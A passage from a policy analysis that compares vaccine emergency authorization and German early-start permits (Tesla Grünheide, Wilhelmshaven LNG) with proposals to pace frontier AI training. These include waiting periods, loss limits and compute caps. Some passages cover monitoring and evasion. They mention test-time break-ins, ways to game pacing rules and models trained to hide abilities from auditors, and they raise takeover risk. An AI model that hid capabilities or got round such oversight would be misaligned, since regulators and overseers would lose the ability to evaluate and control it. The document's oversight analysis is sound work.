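| FDA authorizes the vaccine | December 11 | 226 |
| First US shots outside trials | December 14 | 229 |

In phase 1, researchers tested two candidate vaccines in groups of 15 people, with three people in each group getting a placebo. An internal committee reviewed the results before the researchers raised the dose. The researchers then chose one vaccine and one dose and used them throughout the main phase, which enrolled about 44,000 people. Half got the vaccine and half got a placebo.

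Eight vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with confirmed Covid-19 from a week after the second dose. The researchers had watched the two groups for almost the same total time, 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so the calculation is simple:

Efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 2,214) ÷ (162 ÷ 2,222) = 95%

The FDA had asked for efficacy of at least 50%. The result came quickly in large part because infections were common during the pandemic. The final analysis was due after 164 cases, however long they took to appear, so if infections had been half as common, the researchers would have waited roughly twice as long.

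The trial also had a stopping rule in case the vaccine made the disease worse. A team that knew who had received the vaccine checked severe cases as they came in. It would stop the trial if the vaccinated group had so many more severe cases that the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance was 5% or less. With two equal groups, five severe cases, all in the vaccinated group, would have been enough, because the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

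### Two months of follow-up

The FDA wanted trials to have followed at least half of their vaccinated participants for two months after the last dose. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. It also gives a first indication of whether protection fades once the body's early response has passed.

Two months of follow-up was already a concession to the emergency. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials, explained that the agency generally requires six months of safety follow-up for a full license. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. Krause and Gruber warned that going below two months "could destroy the scientific credibility" of an authorization.

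The rule also made authorization before the presidential election on November 3 very unlikely. The White House held up the FDA's guidance, and an official told the AP that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement (*White House blocks FDA guidelines*). Deccan Herald's *How the USFDA stood up to Donald Trump* (2020) reports that chief of staff Mark Meadows told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn on September 23 to drop the requirement. FDA scientists then put a condensed version of the guidance in an appendix to the papers for an advisory meeting and posted it on October 6, with about an hour's notice to the White House.

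The White House cleared the formal guidance later that day. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reported that Trump called the guidance a "political hit job" on Twitter.

But two administration officials said the guidance had gone through the normal review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). The main evidence against their account is Hahn's interview with the House's Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. He said that Meadows and others had objected to the 60 days and that the FDA published the appendix without asking for approval. Hahn had an interest in looking firm, but his account is consistent with Trump's public statement on September 23 that the White House might not approve the guidance.

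The FDA had been less firm earlier that year. It authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients on thin evidence and revoked the authorization in June. In August, Hahn exaggerated the benefits of plasma treatment at a White House press conference and had to apologize. Unlike those decisions, the vaccine rule was a specific number with a medical reason behind it, and once it was public, anyone could see if the FDA abandoned it. Executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck had also called for the guidelines to be published, since a vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell.

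The requirement did affect the date. By November 4 the trial had recorded 94 cases, enough for its first efficacy analysis, but the median follow-up was still slightly under two months. Ten days later, 50.6% of the vaccinated people in the main safety group had passed eight weeks, only about 110 people more than half. Among everyone enrolled, including about 14,000 people who joined later, the share was 43.9%. The FDA accepted the smaller group because it was larger than the 30,000 people in the original plan. That was reasonable, but it shows that regulators still have some discretion in applying a numerical rule.

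Waiting also left people unprotected while nearly 20,000 Americans were dying each week that winter, based on the death counts that the FDA and GAO gave for the end of November and early February. An earlier authorization could have saved some of them, but probably far fewer than 20,000 for each week gained, because doses were scarce. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times as many as there were. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million.

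### Harms too rare for a trial

The trial was good at finding common side effects. Among vaccinated people who kept symptom diaries, 84% had a reaction at the injection site and 63% felt tired. Swollen lymph nodes were much more common in the vaccine group. Four vaccinated people and nobody in the placebo group developed Bell's palsy, a weakness of the face. The FDA judged that four cases were no more than it would expect by chance and asked for further monitoring.

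More serious but much rarer harms came to light once millions of people had been vaccinated.

| Harm | Vaccine and group | Reported rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Pfizer, all recipients | 11.1 per million doses | Warnings from the start of use |
| Anaphylaxis | Moderna, all recipients | 2.5 per million doses | Warnings from the start of use |
| Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart | Pfizer, boys aged 16 and 17 | About 106 per million second doses | FDA warning in June 2021 |
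| Blood clots with low platelets | Johnson & Johnson, all recipients | About 3 per million doses | Ten-day pause in April 2021; strict limits from May 2022 |

Britain started using the Pfizer vaccine before the United States and recorded two severe allergic reactions on the first day, according to RAPS's *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA's VRBPAC* (2020). The FDA could then plan a warning before it authorized the vaccine. The trial had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, which made this harm harder to find.

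Health officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine about six weeks after its authorization, when they had found six cases of the clotting disorder among some 6.8 million doses. They resumed its use with a warning. A year later, after confirming 60 cases, nine of them fatal, the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

A slower process probably would not have found these harms first. If a harm does not appear among *n* people, a researcher can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n*. The Pfizer trial had about 21,700 vaccinated participants, so it could rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 7,200. Every harm in the table is rarer than that. A trial would have needed more than 300,000 vaccinated people to expect a single case of the clotting disorder. More months of observation would not have helped, since allergic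 reactions usually start within minutes and myocarditis within days.

The evidence was weakest for teenagers. The FDA argued in its briefing document that safety in young adults could reasonably be extrapolated to 16- and 17-year-olds, although the trial had vaccinated fewer than 150 of them. Boys of that age later had the highest reported rate of myocarditis after vaccination. Even at that rate, a trial would have had to vaccinate nearly 10,000 boys to expect one case, so the practical remedy was a plan to find rare harms quickly after authorization.

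The FDA made a plan for continued safety monitoring a condition of authorizing Pfizer's vaccine. Pfizer had to report serious adverse events to the government within 15 days and review all its safety data every month. It also planned three studies, each lasting 30 months. The agency could revise or revoke the authorization if the evidence changed.

Early authorization reduced the evidence researchers could collect later, because people in the placebo group now had good reason to get the vaccine, and those who did could no longer serve as a comparison. The FDA wanted trials to keep their placebo groups as long as feasible. Pfizer planned to tell participants which injection they had received if they asked and were eligible for the vaccine, and to offer the vaccine to the rest of the placebo group after six months.

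### Applying this to AI

Operation Warp Speed risked money on preparing factories while trials were still collecting evidence, so that both would be ready at the same time. This saved months, but the government still waited for phase 3 results and two months of follow-up before deciding to vaccinate the public.

AI companies already build data centers before anyone has approved the product, as vaccine makers did with factories, and they do it without a government program. The Abilene site alone will cost more than twice what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. AI still lacks the other part of the vaccine model, a decision on the product that has to wait for evidence.

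The vaccine comparison fails once training begins. Producing millions of doses early risked only money, because a dose in a freezer harms nobody. A model can cause harm during training or internal use, and the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests. This makes training and internal use more like a human trial than like manufacturing doses.

Some safeguards from human trials would suit AI. The FDA has 30 days to object before the first volunteer gets a dose, whereas a company can start training a model the same day it notifies the European AI Office. Human trials also start with small groups. A developer could similarly give a new model to a few staff with limited permissions, and expand access only after reviewing what the model did. The developer could also write down beforehand which results would make it stop, as Pfizer's researchers did.

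Rolling review would be harder to copy for AI. Pfizer fixed its vaccine and dose before the main phase of its trial, so early data applied to the product that people later received. An AI model keeps changing until training ends, so a regulator could read test results as they arrive but would have to repeat the important tests on the finished model. Only the preparation for those tests could safely be done during training, where it would add no delay.

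AI has no obvious equivalent of the FDA's two-month follow-up period. The FDA based that figure on long experience of when vaccine reactions begin, and nobody has comparable records of how long dangerous behavior takes to appear in a new model. Monitoring after release also offers less protection with AI than with vaccines. Regulators could halt use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A single AI failure could also harm many people at once, whereas each vaccine injury affected one person.

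## German industrial construction: building before the final permit

German law lets a company build a factory before it has final approval, provided the company pays to restore the site if the authorities refuse the permit. The company would then have far more to discard than vaccine makers, who could produce doses before approval because they could throw them away if a trial failed. Tesla built most of its car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, on these terms. In 2022, when Germany urgently needed gas terminals, its parliament went further and removed part of the review.

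### The early-start permit

Under Germany's main emissions law, a company needs a permit to build a large plant that could pollute its surroundings or endanger its neighbors. Section 8a lets the company ask to start work while the authority is still reviewing the main application. LAI's *Verfahrensbeschleunigung durch Teilgenehmigung und vorzeitigen Beginn* (2026), guidance from a working group of federal and state officials, explains the conditions:

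- The authority must think it more likely than not that it will grant the final permit.
- The company or the public must have a legitimate interest in an early start.
- The company must promise to pay for any damage the early work causes, even without fault, and to restore the site if the authority refuses the permit.
- It must be possible to undo the work.

If a company meets these conditions, the authority should normally let it start building before the final permit. The authority needs at least a provisional opinion from every agency concerned, and the more the company wants to build, the more confident the authority must be in its forecast that the final permit will be granted. The authority usually waits until the public has had time to object, but it doesn't have to. Its forecast isn't binding, so it can still refuse the final permit. In the meantime, the company may test its machines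 but may not start commercial production.

Almost any building counts as reversible because the company can demolish it. Officials therefore look at whether the company could afford to demolish the building and whether demolishing it would waste an unreasonable amount of money. They can also demand a security deposit.

An early start saves the company time by letting it build before the review ends, but it does not shorten the review. LAI warns that an early start gives officials extra work and can make a complex review take longer.

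### Nineteen early permits at Grünheide

The permit procedure for Tesla's factory in Brandenburg took 26 months, from January 3, 2020, until the state's environmental agency granted the final permit on March 4, 2022. During that time the agency issued 19 early-start permits, according to a press release from the state's environment ministry (MLUK, *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)*, 2022). Under these permits, Tesla built much of the factory, laid its pipes and power lines, and installed and tested most of the machinery.

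Opponents objected above all to the loss of forest and the risk to local groundwater. In February 2020, the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the first halt, stopping the forest clearing for a few days before letting Tesla continue on February 20. According to LAI, the court considered what kind of forest it was. A commercial forest that is regularly cut and replanted can count as replaceable, while an old natural forest might not, because it would take so long to grow back. That December, judges again stopped part of the clearing, this time to protect hibernating reptiles.

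In June 2021 a lower court rejected an urgent application by two conservation groups against the machine tests (VG Frankfurt (Oder), *Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) weist Eilantrag zweier Naturschutzverbände*, 2021). The last early permit limited the tests to 2,000 car bodies, a figure Tesla confirmed in its own report to the agency. That is about a day and a half of production at the factory's full capacity of 500,000 cars a year.

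The main review continued during construction. Tesla changed its plans several times, so the agency put the documents on public display again in June 2020 and June 2021. Officials and opponents discussed 414 objections over several days in the fall of 2020, and by the end of the third display there were 813. Tesla found the process too slow, and sixteen months after applying it complained in a court brief that German procedures treated a project meant to fight climate change like a coal plant.

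The final permit was 536 pages long and had more than 400 conditions, 96 of which dealt with drinking water, wastewater and rainwater. Tesla also had to monitor the groundwater regularly. By then, Tesla had cleared 164 of the 312 hectares of forest in its application. In return, it had to plant almost 318 hectares of new forest by the end of 2022, and it had already planted 97% of that.

Tesla handed over the first cars on March 22, 18 days after the final permit. Tesla Oracle's *First Giga Berlin-made Tesla Model Y deliveries are expected to happen* (2022) had given that date in advance. If Tesla had waited for the permit before building, and construction had taken just as long, the first cars would have come about two years later.

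### Could Brandenburg still have refused?

Each month of building before the final permit makes a refusal harder. Tesla formally carried the whole risk, but a refusal in March 2022 would have meant demolishing a nearly finished factory, and the agency would have had to contradict its own forecasts. It is hard to imagine the state refusing at that point, and its premier, Dietmar Woidke, called the approval a great success for Brandenburg (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik*, 2022).

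But the approval is weak evidence that the money already spent influenced the decision. Officials can allow an early start only if they expect to approve the project, so most such projects should win approval even if the finished buildings don't affect anyone's judgment. Brandenburg's politicians might have wanted the factory just as much if the site had still been forest. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare refusal rates for similar projects that did and did not start early.

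The authorities kept some power over the finished factory. Tesla had to meet several of the conditions before it could start operating, including fire protection and instruments to measure air pollution, and the authorities had to check that it had done so. The courts had also shown that they would stop work, and had done so before more trees were cut down, whereas xAI's first turbines in Memphis ran without a ruling on whether they were legal.

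The pressure probably mattered most for questions that permit conditions could not fix later. In 2022 the agency could still require a better filter or a taller chimney, but it could no longer realistically reject the site. Officials had in effect settled the location by February 2020, when they let Tesla clear the forest. They did so within seven weeks of opening the procedure and seven months before they discussed the objections with the public.

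Since July 2024, the law has made it easier to start building before the final permit on existing industrial sites and when changing existing plants. In these cases, the authority no longer has to predict whether it will approve the whole project. It checks only that the early work is lawful, and it can give permission before the public has seen the application. This removes the main safeguard against building something the authority will later have good reason to refuse.

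### The 2022 gas terminal law

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany set out to replace Russian pipeline gas, partly with liquefied natural gas (LNG) that arrives by ship. Germany had no LNG import terminal, and the quickest solution was to charter ships that turn the liquid back into gas, moor them at a jetty and connect them to the gas network.

A law of May 24, 2022 shortened the review of these projects (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases*, 2022). The table compares the law's changes with the ordinary procedure for a project that needs an environmental impact assessment, a study of its effects on nature and people.

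| Step | Ordinary procedure | Floating terminals under the 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment | Required | Dropped if faster approval would help avert a gas crisis |
| Public display of the documents | One month | One week |
| Time to object after the display | One month | One week |
| Early start | After the company has submitted all essential documents | Possible with documents missing, and normally before the public has its say |
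| Measures to make up for damage to nature | Set in the approval | Up to two years after the approval |

The law also required officials to presume that a terminal's use of seawater would normally do no serious harm, although a review should determine whether it does. Legal challenges did not suspend a permit, and they went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, whose rulings could not be appealed.

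Terminals on land still needed an environmental assessment, and other environmental laws continued to apply. Before approving a floating terminal without an assessment, officials had to publish the draft decision and their reasons, though only for four days. Most of the law was set to expire in June 2025.

### Wilhelmshaven

The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, with the ship *Höegh Esperanza*.

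| Event at Wilhelmshaven | Date in 2022 | Days after first pile |
|---|---|---|
| Application for the jetty and an early start | April 25 | −10 |
| Early-start permit for the jetty | April 29 | −6 |
| First pile | May 5 | 0 |
| Gas terminal law takes effect | June 1 | 27 |
| Final approval of the jetty | October 4 | 152 |
| Opening of the finished jetty | November 15 | 194 |
| Permits to operate the ship and discharge its water | December 16 | 225 |
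| Opening of the terminal | December 17 | 226 |

The companies that built the Wilhelmshaven LNG terminal counted ten months in all, according to OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022). The federal government's account of the opening, *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed*, gives less than 200 days from planning to commissioning, which is too short. The 194 days in Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* match the time from the first pile to the finished jetty. Ten months is still less than half the time Tesla's review took, although a jetty, a chartered ship and 26 kilometers of pipeline are a simpler project than a car factory.

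Building began before the new law existed, under an ordinary early-start permit. Lower Saxony's water and coastal agency, NLWKN, granted the permit four days after the application. According to NLWKN's *Zulassung des vorzeitigen Beginns der Massnahme 1* (2022), the application included only the first chapter of the environmental impact report, and two studies of the effects on water were still drafts. The agency set detailed conditions, such as quieter pile-driving to protect porpoises, and could revoke the permit at any time. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2022), an environmental group, filed an objection on May 4, but work started the next day.

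Uniper, the energy company that operates the terminal, got its own early-start permit for the remaining structures while part of its main application was still missing (VesselFinder, *State Trade Supervisory Authority Oldenburg says "yes" to early start*, 2022).

When NLWKN approved the jetty in October, crews had been building for 152 of the 194 days that the work took. The early start explains most of the speed of construction, but the permission for it covered only building and testing, so the terminal could not have opened under it. NLWKN's *Vermerk zur Gewährung der Ausnahme von den Anforderungen* (2022) estimates that an environmental assessment would have taken several months, including a month for the public display and another for comments. The ship was due in early December, so with a full assessment, a finished terminal might have stood unused for much of the winter.

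An early start saves time by letting a company build during the review. The review still covers the same questions, and the company bears the cost if the permit is refused. The gas terminal law saved time by letting officials skip some of those questions, and any harm they missed would fall on the coast and the people who make their living from it, such as mussel fishers.

### What courts and monitoring found

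The main dispute has been about chlorine. The ship pumps in seawater to warm the liquid gas and makes chlorine from the salt to keep mussels and barnacles out of its pipes. Some of the chlorine flows into the Jade, the bay at Wilhelmshaven. An environmental group sued, arguing that the operator should use ultrasound instead, or at least chlorinate in short bursts.

The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the suit on December 19, 2024, two years after the terminal opened (BVerwG, *Wasserrechtliche Erlaubnis zur Einleitung von Abwasser in die Jade bei Wilhelmshaven*, 2024). The court held that the one-week display was lawful and that chlorination was the best proven method for such ships. It considered neither alternative proven enough to require.

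But the judgment does not show that the missing assessment would have been useless. The case concerned only the discharge permit, which the court said needed no assessment of its own because officials would in principle consider the discharge when they assessed the ship. The 2022 law did not require anyone to assess the ship. In a legal opinion published by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, Ziehm (2023) argued that the law largely breached EU law and that starting construction early could leave unlawful structures in place. The court has rejected the EU law argument as it applies to the one-week display.

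The monitoring results are reassuring so far. After eleven months of operation, chlorine and its by-products were mostly below detectable levels, according to Aussiedlerbote's *LNG terminal without negative impact on water quality*, which cites NLWKN. NLWKN's *Zusammenfassung Ueberwachungsergebnisse f. Umweltausschuss LK Friesland* describes fairly thorough sampling, with daily chlorine samples at the ship's outlets and monthly ones near the ship and farther away, at three depths and four points in the tide. Researchers had also recorded the state of the water before the ship arrived, for comparison. But eleven months is too short to rule out slow effects on marine life, and NLWKN was checking the results of its own permit.

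Monitoring can detect harm, but someone still has to act on later findings. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026) complained that the ship was still using chlorine in July 2026, although the state's environment minister had announced a switch to another method. NLWKN had not required a switch.

The public also had little chance to influence the decision. The 2022 law allowed an official hearing, but according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the authorities chose not to hold one. They held an information event on October 25, three weeks after approving the jetty.

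In its first year the terminal supplied about 4 billion cubic meters of gas, around 6% of German consumption, according to LNG Industry's *Germany’s first LNG terminal celebrates first anniversary* (2023). That was less than the minimum of 5 billion a year the builders had expected, but the law's supporters can fairly say that the terminal would have missed its purpose if it had opened after the winter.

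Wilhelmshaven also shows pressure on a final decision more clearly than Grünheide does. The ship arrived on December 15. The state trade inspectorate's 118-page permit to operate it, *Immissionsschutzrechtliche Genehmigung* (Staatliches Gewerbeaufsichtsamt Oldenburg, 2022), is dated December 16. The chancellor and three federal and state ministers responsible for the economy or finance opened the terminal on December 17. The inspectorate may have had good reasons for everything in the permit, but it could hardly have refused it on December 16.

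### A refused training run leaves a usable building

A data center is more like the gas ship than the car factory. If German officials had turned the ship away, its owner could have chartered it to another port, and the operator of a similar ship at Lubmin did move it along the coast in 2024. Likewise, a company that may not start one training run can use the finished data center for other work. It is therefore reasonable to let construction run ahead of the review of a model, because a refusal before training starts doesn't waste the building. Once training begins, reviewers are again under pressure to let the project continue, because the company loses the money spent on a half-trained model if it has to abandon it.

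## Proposals to tie the pace of AI development to review

Refusing approval wastes the least money before a training run starts, but most recent proposals for tying AI development to review would take effect later. They belong to a debate about "pacing", which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what the word would mean in practice. By early December, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and several research groups had described mechanisms specific enough to compare.

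### Most of the work before the run

An earlier proposal would add no waiting. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, argued in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that developers can and should do most risk management work before the final training run, when it burdens them least. A developer would decide in advance how a model might cause harm, which test result would signal danger, and which safeguards must be in place if the model reaches that result. After training, its staff would mainly run the tests and compare the results with the ones chosen in advance.

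This keeps most of the review from adding to the schedule, as when a company finishes a six-week assessment while electricians are still fitting out the building. It also gives an outside reviewer something definite to read before training. But a company could technically comply with a vague plan unless somebody outside had to approve it. A plan also covers only the dangers that its writers thought of. GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities two months into testing and couldn't have listed them beforehand.

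### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the wording:

- A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, test frontier models.
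- Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee. They judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

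The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would turn the other parts into a review gate, which neither Europe's notification rule nor California's SB 53 provides.

The first principle comes closest to a mandatory pre-training risk assessment, but it ties the assessment to the start of training without setting a minimum number of days between them. A company could finish the document the night before training, and at Abilene a run the size of Grok 4's would finish two weeks later. Lawmakers could require the assessment 30 days before training, the same time the FDA has to object before a vaccine's first human trial. They would also have to define a "new" frontier model, or a company could avoid the assessment by continuing to train an old one. Anthropic's disclosure about its own training compute suggests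 that a definition based on compute would miss many strong models.

Embedded evaluators would help establish when a company first knew that it would train a model, a problem the European rule leaves unsolved. Someone with an employee's access can see the small test runs and the chip reservation, often weeks before the large run. A company could still hold the important conversations elsewhere, but it would have to hide its plans from people who work alongside its staff.

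Amodei thinks any decision to block a model should follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials do not act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He seems right, because the NRC could compare TerraPower's calculations with a dose limit, while an AI agency would have to defend its refusal in court without a comparable standard.

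### What the waiting period covers

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this to a degree. According to Anthropic figures reported by the blog Noahpinion, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement in one open-ended safety research project, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, achieved 23%. If each model speeds up work on the next, reviewers have less time with each generation. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

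Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. It promises that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security staff can use the model immediately (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Constantin reported that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

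The promise doesn't restrict the start of training. Anthropic could begin pretraining a successor the day after it finishes a model, as long as the finished model doesn't help with the research. The promise also doesn't cover other internal work, such as writing ordinary business software.

The 14-day wait gives reviewers a short period to examine a finished model before it contributes to the next one. METR's 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would just fit. But the wait ends whatever the reviewers find. Without a power to block, it only delays the model's use, and on day 15 the company can use a model that did badly in tests.

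A company could get around a version written into law by declaring that a new model is not significantly better than the last, or by improving its models in steps too small to count. It could also use an unfinished copy of a model and argue that training has not ended, or describe research as safety work when the results also make models more capable.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact copy of a model. The developer could then use that copy only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, initially 10 and possibly 90 later. The rule would apply to a whole family of models once any copy was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because the comparison is always with that earlier model, a series of small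 improvements would eventually trigger the rule. The auditor could release one copy early to respond to a specific emergency.

annawang considered blocking the training of the next copy as well and decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer copies for testing, and they would keep discovering better methods during the wait and use them all at once afterward. So even this stricter version leaves the start of training alone.

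### How much time it would buy

Researchers have estimated how long these measures would delay very powerful AI. The estimates in the table are for different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
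| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI | Dean and Larsen |

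In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that the gain is small because the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. During each wait, the company loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one, not 60 days of research. This loss recurs with each new model, so the total delay can still exceed 60 days. Postponing a single training run delays progress even less, because the company keeps improving its methods in the meantime.

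Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he called generous. The order of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

Amodei argued in the fall that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not gain that much time. For review, however, the relevant measure is how long testers have with each model, not the delay to superintelligence. Sixty days with every important model would be four to five times what outside testers have recently had, even if the whole field slowed down by only a few months.

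### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that could apply before a training run. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone, according to the passage quoted by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

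Loss = average of −log(p)

Perplexity = e^loss

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

The proposal's main advantage for review is that, before training a model, a company could use small test runs to find out whether the model would cross the limit. Loss also falls when a company finds better algorithms, a gain that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which a METR employee made a similar point.

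OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a company would have taken more than 16 months to reach a limit set 0.03 below the best current model's loss, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the new rate, it would take ten weeks, and whoever sets the monitoring milestones would have to work at that speed.

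Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses. Losses are hard to compare between companies, loss is detached from the evaluations that officials could act on, it doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think the first weakness would be easy to fix, because a third party could test every company's models on the same set of text.

Kaplan gave a friendly reply and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he raised three objections, summarized by the Chinese news site Phoenix in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026). Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, a stronger model. A company could also change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model.

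His third objection, the most serious for safety, is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He thinks this carries a greater risk that a model's behavior will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Such a limit could therefore move work from a stage that reviewers can forecast to one they understand less well.

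Larsen and colleagues illustrate how easy cheating could be. A model that never produces the letter Z might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. That trick would be obvious, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

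Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what reviewers care about. But the first two can only be measured on a finished model, so they would suit a decision about internal use, such as the one at the end of Amodei's waiting period, and not a decision about whether to start pretraining. A sensible rule would use forecast loss before the training run and Kaplan's measures after it.

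A limit also creates what these researchers call an overhang. Companies keep discovering better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use, and could jump ahead when the limit rises. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the same problem in its reply to Pachocki. Larsen and colleagues reply that the benefit of the extra time may still outweigh the harm from the later jump, especially if the limit rises gradually. The FAA raised Boeing's production cap in steps of four or five planes a month. AI regulators would find such steps harder to design, because they can't count capability the way the FAA counts planes.

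Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though Pachocki's post did not specify who would do so. They consider the limit weaker than other proposals because later training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Disclosing and capping compute

The AI Futures Project's plan, proposed by Dean and Larsen, tracks how a company uses its chips and doesn't depend on measuring any model. The company would record every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, adjust for differences in chip speed, and publish each category's share of the total. An independent auditor would check the figures. In the second part of the plan, the company would move compute from capability research to other uses.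 The version behind the one-year estimate would limit capability research to 15% of the company's total compute.

This cap applies all the time, whether or not a company is about to train a model, so it is harder to evade by arguing about dates. It would also lengthen training runs. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents would have 300,000 for all its capability research. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 48 days on all 300,000, compared with about a week on the full 2 million.

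Mislabeling capabilities work is probably an easier way for a company to cheat than hiding chips or renting them under another name. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, including safety research that also makes models stronger and customer conversations that the company later trains on. They admit they cannot give a precise definition. People and AI systems would both classify jobs, and an auditor would have to settle thousands of borderline cases that the company knows more about.

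A cap on the share of compute used for capability research also gets weaker as a company builds more data centers. Cutting that share from 66%, as in their example, to 15% divides the compute for that research by 4.4. If the company's total compute doubled every seven months, as the record for compute at a single site has, research would be back to its original amount after about 15 months, though it would still have less than it would without the cap.

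Dean and Larsen describe the one-year delay as a rough estimate. They published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail. They also do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable system. The disclosures could be useful sooner. Most other limits need a way to check that a company isn't using unmonitored chips to break the rule.

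### A speed limit in economic theory

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a mathematical reason for limiting how fast a technology grows, instead of taxing it or setting one permanent ceiling. In their model, people can learn about a technology's dangers by expanding it, which may irreversibly spread something harmful, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

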